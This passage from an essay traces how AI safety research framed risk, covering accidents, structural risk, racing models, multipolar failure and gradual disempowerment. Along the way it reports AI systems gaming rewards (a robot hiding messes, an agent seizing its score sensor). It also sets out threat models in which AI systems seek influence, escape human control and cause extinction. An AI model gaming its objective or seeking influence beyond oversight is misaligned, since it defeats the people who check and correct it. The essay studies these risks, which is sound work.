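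Many researchers would have agreed with the complaint. Conn (2016), introducing an interview with Amodei that August in *Transcript*, recalled that speakers at the White House's AI symposia that summer had often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. A paper that opened with machines converting the solar system into computers would have been unlikely to persuade them.

Amodei and colleagues define accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective function, take too little care over the learning process, or make other mistakes in building a machine-learning system. This definition sets no limit on the size of the harm. They then describe five problems, using the imaginary office-cleaning robot:

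- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster, and its objective gives no weight to vases.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot covers a mess with something it cannot see through, or hides from people who might tell it about a new mess.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones. It cannot ask the staff about every object, so it has to learn the difference from a few answers.
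- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out new ways of mopping, but should never experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Cleaning methods that the robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a badly chosen objective. Oversight becomes a problem when the designers know what they want but it is impractical to check often whether the system is doing it. Problems of safe exploration and distributional shift can arise even when the objective is right, because a robot may do harm while it is learning or because its training did not prepare it for new surroundings.

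The discussion of side effects shows why these problems appealed to people who liked to build and test things. Penalising the robot for breaking vases is easy, but nobody can list everything else it might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider penalising change in general, by reducing the robot's reward the further the room gets from its starting state. But a robot trained this way would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room.

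A better measure might compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. This ignores changes the robot did not cause. But standing still can be harmful, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designers describe the room, since a spinning fan might count as a constant feature or as something that changes all the time.

Another proposal is to penalise the robot for having too much potential influence. Researchers already had a similar measure, "empowerment", which captures how much control an agent's possible actions give it over its surroundings. But Amodei and colleagues show that empowerment can be low even when an agent could do enormous harm. Choosing whether to press a button gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off electricity to a million houses.

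Researchers could work on these problems without believing in superintelligence. They could test the proposals in a simulated room and publish the results at an ordinary conference. Yet the problems were close to the ones that worried Bostrom and Karnofsky. A robot that blinds itself to avoid seeing dirt uses the same sort of trick as the Atari-playing agent that takes over its score sensor. Amodei and colleagues expected such problems to become more important as systems learned by interacting with their surroundings, worked in more complicated environments and acted with less supervision.

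There is some evidence that this approach recruited people. Two years later, in a guest post on the Future of Life Institute's website, Sodhani (2018) called the paper "still one of the most important pieces on AI safety". This evidence is modest, since the institute was itself trying to interest people in AI risk. Other researchers' continued use of the framework years later is stronger evidence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains safety problems with the same cleaning robot, now in a household, and contrasts the paper with a 2022 survey that defined safety more widely to include monitoring and systemic effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the list as a commonly cited taxonomy and compares three of the problems with real cases to find out what the framework leaves out.

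Continued use shows that the paper helped define the subject, even for its critics, but it does not show that many people changed what they worked on. Amodei and colleagues reviewed a large existing literature on robustness and safe exploration, so some researchers could have carried on with the same work and started calling it AI safety.

Better evidence about recruitment comes from Daniel Dewey, the Open Philanthropy programme officer in charge of AI risk. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), a talk he gave a year after the paper appeared, he divided the subject into misalignment risks, which concern whether AI systems reliably do what their operators want, and strategic risks, which concern how powerful governments and companies react to advanced AI. Strategic risks include arms races, pre-emptive conflict, misuse by whoever gains a large advantage, and races that leave less time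 and money for safety.

Dewey said that strategic risks had historically received less emphasis in the effective altruism community, a movement of people trying to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Open Philanthropy was also finding them harder to fund. Machine-learning departments already had professors and doctoral students with the skills to work on misalignment, and Open Philanthropy could support them through familiar academic channels. It had made large grants to groups led by Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. Dewey found it easier than expected to interest AI researchers in the problems.

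No university department had a comparable supply of strategists, who would need to understand geopolitics, technology policy and the history of earlier technologies, and know enough about machine learning to follow developers' forecasts. Dewey admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field" and described its efforts so far as scattered and experimental. When an audience member suggested that strategic considerations might be the biggest risk, he did not dispute it, and replied that people needed to become experts in advance and work on the subject full time.

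Dewey's talk gives the clearest evidence that convenience mattered as well as the size of the danger. He thought both kinds of risk were important, but universities could supply researchers for only one of them. That shortage helps explain why the imbalance survived once a funder was looking for people to support in both areas, though it cannot explain why Yudkowsky and Bostrom had chosen misalignment years earlier.

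### "AI accidents" as a more persuasive name

In 2017 Lee Sharkey proposed that people working on AI safety say "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". He wanted to end a public quarrel between two sides that he thought agreed about most dangers. Someone who laughed at the idea of a hostile superintelligence might still worry about self-driving car crashes or racist algorithms in courts. Sharkey put all of these on one scale of accidents, and placed a household robot that cooks the cat for dinner somewhere in the middle. The two sides could then cooperate on preventing accidents in general and disagree only about how large they might become.

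He expected the new term to help with newcomers too. "AI risk" made people think of evil machines, whereas "accident" made it clear that nobody had to intend harm. It could also help officials, who might be embarrassed to mention human extinction to a superior but could comfortably raise the possibility of a large accident. One reader, a public policy student, said that mentioning AI risk usually drew funny looks, and planned to try the new phrase on classmates.

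Sharkey noted that engineers in other fields talk about car accidents and bridge collapses, not vaguely about "car risk" or "bridge risk". He saw it as an advantage that a precise term excludes competing ideas, such as air pollution from the mass use of cars. This is a reasonable way to define the job of an engineer designing brakes. But if "accidents" became the usual name for the dangers of AI, people could easily overlook structural harms. Sharkey acknowledged that some catastrophic risks are not accidents, and he wanted to keep the broader term for them.

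Readers also objected that the word "accident" suggests a one-off event that interrupts a system's normal behaviour, as when a car skids on ice. The classic fear about AI is that a system will cause a disaster by carrying out its goal consistently and well, as the pi-calculating machine does when it turns on humanity. Calling this an accident might lead people to imagine a fault that programmers could find and repair, when the fault lies in what the system was built to do.

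Other readers worried that a wide range of robotics projects might claim funds meant for alignment, because almost any work that stops robots from bumping into things could qualify as accident prevention. One compared this to chemists relabelling their research when nanotechnology was fashionable. Another warned that people might get agreement on the mild idea of preventing accidents and then treat it as support for a much more controversial programme about superintelligence.

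The proposal offers little evidence of why the focus began. Sharkey was trying to change how people spoke in 2017, when researchers had already been working on misaligned agents for years, often under the name "AI risk". But the proposal does show that some people valued the term "accident" for its effect on an audience as well as for its accuracy. Olah's announcement a year earlier had a similar diplomatic purpose, though he and his co-authors also gave researchers problems to work on.

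### The case for the focus, and what it cost

The best defence of the early focus is that almost any good outcome involving very powerful agents requires some success with alignment, whether or not capability rises suddenly. If nobody can make a powerful agent do what its operators want, good laws and good intentions will not be enough. For example, governments could agree to put the most advanced system under the control of a trusted international body, but the agreement would fail if that body could not control the system.

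There was also a case for starting early, since it takes years to train researchers and the dangerous behaviour might not appear in tests. Dewey had heard experts disagree widely about how hard alignment would be. Some thought developers would solve it anyway while making AI useful, while others saw many problems that nobody knew how to approach. He argued that if the problems turned out to be easier than expected, having built a research field would still be a pretty good worst case. This made early work on alignment a reasonable choice for a small group with technical skills and little political influence.

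But Dewey's comparison leaves out what the same money and attention could have achieved elsewhere. It justifies some work on alignment but is much less useful for deciding how to divide a larger budget. Choosing problems partly because researchers are available also favours subjects that already have university departments. Subjects without departments then struggle to attract researchers, which makes them look even less promising to the next funder.

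Racing between developers shows a drawback of the early focus on accidents. Yudkowsky and colleagues mentioned the problem in 2010, as did Karnofsky in 2016 and Dewey in 2017. A developer who knows how to build a safe agent may still release an unsafe one to stay ahead of a rival. Alignment research can help by making safety quicker and cheaper, but some incentive to cut corners will remain as long as safety takes any extra time. Governments, customers and the competitors themselves have to reduce that incentive, and the early focus produced few people who could advise them.

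Karnofsky's caution about regulation may have added to the shortage of policy experts, although nobody knows how many more bolder funding would have produced, or whether they would have encouraged bad laws. Either way, waiting left less time to prepare, and Dewey expected governments and companies to coordinate far better with plans experts had prepared in advance than with ones improvised in a crisis.

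## What did the idea of structural risk add in 2019?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe combined two observations in their 2019 article. One was that competition can push competent, well-meaning people into building dangerous AI. Researchers had been saying this for years, usually as a reason to expect accidents. The other was that AI can put such people in situations where they are likely to do something dangerous. This did not fit the existing categories well, because the resulting harm might not involve an AI system at all.

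### The last step before the harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that people who think in terms of accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before a harm, meaning the system that failed or the person who abused it. Their remedies therefore address that step too, such as writing ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restricting obviously dangerous technology and punishing culprits. These remedies can be good, but the causes of a harm and the opportunities to prevent it often go back much further.

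Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. In 1914 the European powers planned to move their armies by rail, on schedules that interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A government that waited to see whether its neighbour was bluffing might face a full army with only part of its own. Even a country that wanted only to defend itself therefore had a reason to mobilise early, and its neighbours could easily mistake this for preparing to attack. The trains worked as intended, and nobody had to misuse them. Historians still argue about how much the railways contributed to the war, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example shows only how the railways could have contributed.

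They compare these situations to an avalanche. Investigators might identify the skier who set it off, but on a steep enough slope another skier would probably have done the same the next day. It may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep.

For a new technology, this means asking how it changes the choices people face. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether it makes defence harder to distinguish from attack, whether dangerous capabilities will spread easily, whether it forces developers to choose between safety and performance, and whether it makes a competition look winner-take-all.

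### How AI could make a crisis more dangerous

The clearest case in 2019 was nuclear deterrence. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and still retaliate has little reason to fire first, and its enemies have little reason to attack it. To be able to retaliate, it must hide or protect enough of its weapons. If AI helped a rival find its submarines, mobile missiles and command centres, the country's leaders might fear losing them all in a surprise attack. In a crisis, they would be under pressure to use their weapons while they still had them.

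AI would have made the war that followed more likely, even if no autonomous weapons were used in it. An engineer could not reduce the danger by making the tracking system more reliable, because greater accuracy would frighten the other side more. It is also unclear whether anyone would be misusing the system, since a government might want it purely for defence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was.

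They describe a similar problem in cyber operations. A state that fears an attack on its networks has reason to break into a rival's networks first to learn what the rival is planning. If the rival discovers the intruders, it cannot easily tell whether they are there to spy or to sabotage. Many analysts worried that AI would help attackers more than defenders, which would give both sides more reason to break in early and to escalate quickly.

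Some of the other examples are economic. AI might favour big companies and so create monopolies, or make it cheaper to replace workers with machines. It might also erode privacy by making personal data easier to collect and sell. Someone could cause several of these harms on purpose, but they could also happen if everyone used AI as its makers intended.

### What happened in the Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used a recent death to illustrate the opposite effect, that of competition on AI. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

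According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its unreliable vision. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared the car would compare badly with competitors' cars if it braked too readily. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

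Nine months after the article appeared, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report confirms that Uber had deliberately limited emergency braking, but it also shows that the early critics of the car's vision were partly right.

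The car's sensors first registered Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian, labelling her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

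The emergency brake described in the article was really two systems. One was part of Uber's own software, which did not brake for one second after it detected an emergency. This gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the human operator time to take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

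The other system was Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The NTSB gives technical reasons for both design choices. Uber told investigators that it had delayed braking because of false alarms. It had disabled Volvo's system because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. These reasons are compatible with commercial pressure, because engineers who want to impress their boss will be especially keen to avoid needless braking. Uber also solved the radar problem after the crash by changing its frequencies. But the reasons don't confirm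 that engineers were worried about rivals or the chief executive, so that part of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account needs other evidence.

Decisions that Uber made months earlier are better evidence for their wider argument. In autumn 2017 the company cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one, partly to run more cars. On the night of the crash, the only operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. A camera inside the car recorded her, but supervisors rarely checked such videos. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and the NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing.

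The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). His view is very close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point. But the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture only among the contributing factors. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, found this inexplicable, because the NTSB had recognised that people cannot stay alert after dozens of uneventful trips along the same route.

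### Would changing one agent's behaviour help?

The disagreement over the operator shows why it matters whether one agent (anyone whose choices affect the outcome) could have prevented a harm by behaving differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start by assuming that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same.

By this test the Uber crash looks like an ordinary accident, because a more careful operator could have prevented it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time. But replacing one operator would have done little to reduce the chance that an Uber test car would hit somebody. Another operator, alone on the same dull route, might have become just as distracted, and Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phones between April 2017 and February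 2018.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe give no numbers, but an invented example makes the difference clearer. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 65 per cent. Removing one developer reduces this only to about 61 per cent. If all ten stay but a common safety rule halves each one's chance to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one disaster falls to about 40 per cent.

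Most of this assumes that the developers are equally dangerous. If one developer had a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the other nine had 1 per cent each, the combined chance would be 54 per cent. Removing the reckless developer would reduce it to 9 per cent, so a regulator should start with that developer.

The 65 per cent total also assumes that the ten developers' failures are independent. If all ten used the same flawed software, they might fail together or not at all, so the total could be much lower. Anyone who applies the test has to consider how the remaining developers would react if one left the race. They might relax because they had one fewer rival, or hurry to win its customers.

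### A model of racing from 2013

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute had already studied those reactions mathematically. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) described a race that can end in disaster even though nobody in it is malicious or incompetent. The journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016, three years before Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about structural risk.

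In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum *μ*. Each also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

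The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When it is large, a team gains little by skipping precautions. When it is below 1, the least skilled team can beat the most skilled one by taking no precautions while the other takes them all.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

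Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose *n* teams all choose the same safety level *s*, and one of them lowers its level by a tiny amount *ε*:

- **The gain.** Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
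- **The loss.** It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

The gain equals the loss at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), where the team has no reason to change. If this value is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). This chance rises with the number of teams and their enmity, and falls as skill becomes more important.

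Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The following table gives the chance of disaster according to their formulas when *μ* is 2:

| Number of teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
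| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, since it can win only by skimping on safety. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead, so the danger is greatest when the race is close. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, cannot tell when taking a risk would help them win.

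The general pattern has exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if skill matters little and the teams are not very hostile. Adding teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With more teams, the winner is more likely to be a strong one, and only weak teams take risks in that situation.

A team that took every precaution on its own would mostly increase its chance of losing the race, so its example would do less good than one might hope. Armstrong and colleagues recommend changing the conditions of the race. Teams could build trust, share discoveries or merge, and researchers could prefer technical approaches in which skipping precautions gives little advantage.

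The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real companies. The model also has a single winner, and a team's only reason to take precautions is to make a disaster less likely if it wins. The model leaves out customers who refuse to buy unsafe products and regulators who fine the sellers, both of whom would give companies another reason to be careful.

The disaster at the end of this race is still an accident with an AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe included this kind of danger alongside the nuclear and economic cases, in which the AI works properly. They also proposed that social scientists and historians should help study AI risk. Scholars in these fields had long explained how wars, segregation and climate change can come about without anyone necessarily wanting them, but had been slow to take an interest in AI.

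They also recommended developing norms and institutions that change many people's behaviour at once. Legislatures, regulators and courts can do this within a country, but it is much harder between countries because no authority stands above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and left it at a disadvantage. If every government reasons this way, each may wait for the others to hold back, and one government's suspicion of a rival may be enough to start the race.

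Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought agreements were possible because everyone shares the danger. Governments had cooperated before, for instance on missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and on the ozone layer in the Montreal Protocol. But an agreement requires a common definition of the problem, a clear rule about what is forbidden, a way to check compliance and a credible punishment for violations. The article explains why an agreement on AI must be designed with these elements and who might help to design it, but does not propose a design itself.

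### Can anyone measure the structural share of risk?

For most of their article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe present structure as a perspective, but near the end they also write about "structural risks" as though these were a separate group. Other writers soon used the term that way. For example, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) refers readers to their article and names accident, misuse and structural risks as three kinds organisations need to manage.

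Sam Clarke, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, co-wrote with Whittlestone the post that recommended treating structure as a perspective. It is hard to say what share of existential risk is structural. Suppose a company in a close race skips a safety test and releases a misaligned agent, which causes a disaster. The test might have prevented the disaster, and so might a slower race. If either would have been enough, each would get 100 per cent of the credit, for a total of 200 per cent. This makes it hard to interpret claims such as David Krueger's, in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural.

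In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) applies the structural perspective to a single problem, people's use of AI for help with difficult decisions. He asks how the problems, the users, the tools and the surrounding incentives could reinforce one another until society depends too heavily on AI. He can do this without deciding whether the result is an accident.

A perspective is less convenient than a topic for dividing up a budget. A funder can count grants for work on nuclear stability, but any grant could in principle support research from a structural perspective. Even someone who wants a broad portfolio of research, as Dafoe did in 2020, needs a list of topics.

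Clarke and Whittlestone describe two groups of risks in which structure is especially important, though they warn that both overlap with accidents and misuse. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as a company trading safety for performance, or competitors gradually handing control to AI systems because they cannot keep up otherwise. The second is risks outside AI that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war. These groups correspond to the two effects Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described.

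The groups are useful because they call for different experts. A specialist in competition between companies might help with the first, but a specialist in deterrence would be more useful for the risk of nuclear war. Clarke later wrote in a comment under the post that the whole vocabulary now seemed to him mostly an unnecessary and confusing abstraction. He thought it enough to remember that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture.

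### Races and organisations

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) turned the distinctions back into categories. It used four, each with its own type of immediate cause. Malicious use has an intentional cause, AI races have an environmental or structural one, and organisational risks have an accidental one. Rogue AIs, which are AI systems that people cannot control, have a cause within the AI system itself.

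This division removes a confusion that dates from the early work on AI accidents. The older division used "accident" both for a laboratory carelessly letting a dangerous model leak and for one building a machine with the wrong goals. The first problem calls for better procedures, and the second for better alignment research. Separating the risks of competitive races from those that arise within organisations is also useful, since a company can be careless without any competitor, and a well-run one can come under pressure to hurry.

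But many real failures belong to two of these categories. Uber had a weak safety culture, which is an organisational risk, and if Zwetsloot and Dafoe were right about the pressure on its engineers, competition contributed as well. Someone who classifies the crash as organisational might recommend a safety department and do nothing about the competitive pressure. "Structural" also becomes a narrower term when it refers mainly to races. Monopolies and the loss of privacy are harder to classify, though Hendrycks and colleagues were writing only about catastrophes.

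Organisational failures may have structural causes. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) uses three historical disasters to argue that organisations can drift towards failure without negligence or malice. On this view, an AI company could complete all its safety tests and evaluations and still become more dangerous, because the same drift affects how people carry them out. Uber is a poor example of this drift, since it lacked many basic safety procedures from the start. But if the argument is correct, a company that adds procedures may still need outsiders to check how its standards are changing.

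### Kilian's feedback loops

Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024, last revised May 2025) is the most detailed attempt to classify structural risks. His first two classes follow Clarke and Whittlestone's groups. In one, existing social conditions make AI more dangerous. For example, developers' habit of publishing their work openly can give hostile states access to powerful models. In the other, AI changes society, as when social media recommendation systems show people more extreme content.

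Kilian's third class is harmful feedback loops, in which each effect strengthens its own cause. His main example is the rivalry between the United States and China. China removed barriers between civilian AI research and its armed forces, which increased American distrust, and the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to Kilian, the restrictions created a black market in chips and encouraged China to develop its own. Each country then had more reason to develop AI quickly.

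The third class shows how two governments can sustain a loop even when each responds sensibly to the other's last move. A list of causes would miss this, because an analyst who looks at one move at a time will see only a reasonable precaution. Seeing the loop also helps identify where to intervene, since a credible promise by either side might calm the other. But loops occur in all three classes, and Kilian concedes that his classification is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". For example, open publication can speed up a race, which can then change what developers are willing to publish.

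He also includes so much that the boundary with misuse almost disappears. For example, he counts using an AI system to design a biological weapon as a case where the system is the underlying cause, though most people would call it misuse. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) extends the term in another direction. It attaches a standard set of structural risks to each type of institution that might shape AI, and lists surveillance and authoritarian control among those of the state. Under Dafoe's ethical definition, much of this would be misuse by a government.

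Kilian's most practical proposal is an index of structural risk, similar to the indices that governments and companies use to judge the political stability of a country. It would combine measures of four things:

- how fast AI is improving and spreading
- how far businesses and armed forces have adopted it
- whether governments and companies are introducing or abandoning good policies
- how much people and organisations depend on it

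Analysts would convert each measure to a common scale, such as 1 to 100, and combine the results into a score for a country or for the world. They could also use the scores to set up simulations in which companies and governments react to one another. These would resemble Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams react to one another, but would have more kinds of participants and more realistic rules.

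Such an index could show a government that its companies were adopting AI much faster than its regulators were preparing for it. But it would measure conditions that might lead to harm, not the chance of harm. Two countries could depend equally on AI and face very different dangers if only one had reliable systems. Kilian acknowledges that experts would have to judge how to turn press reports and new policies into numbers, and that his measures of adoption and dependence are quite similar. Analysts would also have to decide how to weight each measure, and compare past scores with later harms to find out whether the total predicted anything.

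## Which dangers did the focus on accidents leave out?

Even if a laboratory solved the problem that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and could build a powerful agent that did what its owner wanted, several kinds of harm would remain. Many such agents, each acceptable to its owner, could do damage together. People could gradually lose influence over companies and governments that no longer needed them. A few people could use obedient agents to seize power. And companies could keep hurting people through carelessness, or because the harm fell on someone other than their customers.

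Writers had described most of these dangers before 2020, some of them decades earlier. But few technical researchers had worked on them, so researchers knew little about how they would unfold or what an engineer could do about them.

### Many systems, each acceptable to its owner

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a technical research agenda on human extinction, treats the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand tasks to systems. It classifies delegation by the number of people and then the number of systems, so one person instructing one system is "single/single" and many people with many systems is "multi/multi". Critch and Krueger judged that much of the technical research cited as relevant to an AI catastrophe concentrated on the single/single case. Critch and Russell made the same judgement in *TASRA* (2023), a classification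 of risks to society. Neither pair counted the papers, so these are the impressions of people who knew the field well.

Critch and Krueger argue that a single/single world, with one owner and one AI system, would not last. Once the owner could delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders would want a share of the control, and the system's creators might quarrel over how to use it. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and rivals would try to build their own systems. A laboratory that solved its own alignment problem could therefore soon face a world of many owners and many systems.

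The 2010 "flash crash" shows how such a world can go wrong. On 6 May, share-trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell warn that this might not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and more widespread.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story in which a similar process ends in human extinction. Technology companies sell software that can manage a business, and businesses that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction and robotics begin to trade with one another, until together they need no outside suppliers. People get cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so few of them object, and regulators can't follow what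 the companies are doing. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives don't include human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The last step relies on an argument from the 2020 agenda. People can live only within a narrow range of temperatures, air pressures and atmospheric gases, but machines can already work on the seabed and on Mars. Critch and Krueger therefore expect most large changes to the planet would kill people unless someone took care to prevent it.

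Critch retells the story with different details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves and keep the companies' business. The ending stays the same because competition keeps rewarding whoever produces faster. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same result whichever people or machines carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Someone who wanders off will probably catch up with the rest, so it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person alone.

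Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already argued that changing one agent's behaviour might leave a risk about the same. One reason, Critch adds, is that a feedback loop corrects any departure. For example, competition ruins a company that keeps its human managers. He recommends reducing the competitive pressure and giving each system strong preferences against human extinction, and considers both arguably necessary.

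People who put alignment first have a good answer to this story. The software must have been misaligned in the ordinary sense, because the companies' owners did not want to die along with everyone else. An aligned chief executive would have warned the board. Aligned advisers would also have warned the American and Chinese governments, which regulate companies over much smaller dangers and have avoided nuclear war with each other.

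Protecting people doesn't have to ruin a company either. Suppose one company reinvests 99 per cent of its income, while another reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. If their growth rates are proportional to the share of income they reinvest, the second company will have grown about 6,900-fold by the time the first has grown 10,000-fold.

This answer assumes that owners let their systems warn them. A board that fears its rivals might tell its AI chief executive to stop checking in with it, because meetings slow the company down. The system would be obeying its owners, even though every board might wish that they could all slow down. Better alignment would make the order less dangerous, but the boards would still need an agreement to slow down together.

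Critch and Krueger give evidence on both sides of whether people would reach an agreement in time. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that certain industrial gases damage the ozone layer. But in the First World War, armies had machine guns and mustard gas before their commanders had worked out how to fight with them. They do not predict which precedent AI will follow, and conclude only that researchers should think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation before the world needs the answers. The argument supports that conclusion, but it gives less support to putting such work ahead of alignment, because aligned systems could help people negotiate.

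Critch and Russell looked for gaps more systematically. Safety engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram whose branches cover every way something could fail. Critch and Russell drew a similar tree for harm to a whole society, with questions about the people who created the AI.

| Type of harm | Who created the AI, and what they expected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is mainly accountable | The flash crash |
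| Bigger than expected | One group, which expected no major effect on society | Hateful text written to test a filter leaks onto the internet |
| Worse than expected | One group, which expected a major effect but no substantial risk | An email assistant learns to make its users distrust one another |
| Willful indifference | One group, which foresaw harm but did not aim at it | A company keeps a profitable product that creates problems for its users |
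| Criminal weaponization | Creators outside government who intend harm | Terrorism |
| State weaponization | A government that intends harm | War |

Willful indifference is the hardest danger to place in a simple division between accidents and misuse. A company that knowingly pollutes for profit, for example, expects the harm, which makes it hard to call an accident, but has no wish to hurt anyone.

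The tree has a place for every case, but Critch and Russell admit that this proves little, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. Because the tree's questions are about creators, it can hide what users do. If a criminal turns a harmless-looking research prototype into a weapon, the harm counts as "bigger than expected", though most people would call it misuse. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the tree also leaves out how many people, if any, helped to cause the catastrophe.

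### A gradual loss of influence

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described a slower kind of catastrophe in his 2019 post "What failure looks like". *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) summarises its two parts. In the first, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. In the second, developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence. Once these systems are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humanity dies out or loses all its influence.

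A school is one example of how the first part could work. Test scores are easier to measure than understanding, so an AI system that ran a school might drill children for the test, and the published results would improve every year. If similar systems ran hospitals, companies and ministries, people might not notice what they had lost, because all the figures they checked would look good.

Christiano left out the single superintelligence and the sudden rise in capability, but his stories are still about misaligned systems, so they count as accidents.

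In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that present trends and incentives might be enough to make humanity lose its influence, even without openly hostile AI systems or any single transformative advance. For example, a state funded by income tax needs its citizens to work, and its army needs soldiers who will obey. If machines did the work and the fighting, citizens could still vote, but they could no longer put pressure on the government by striking or refusing to serve. The government would then have less reason to look after them, even if every machine did as its operator asked.

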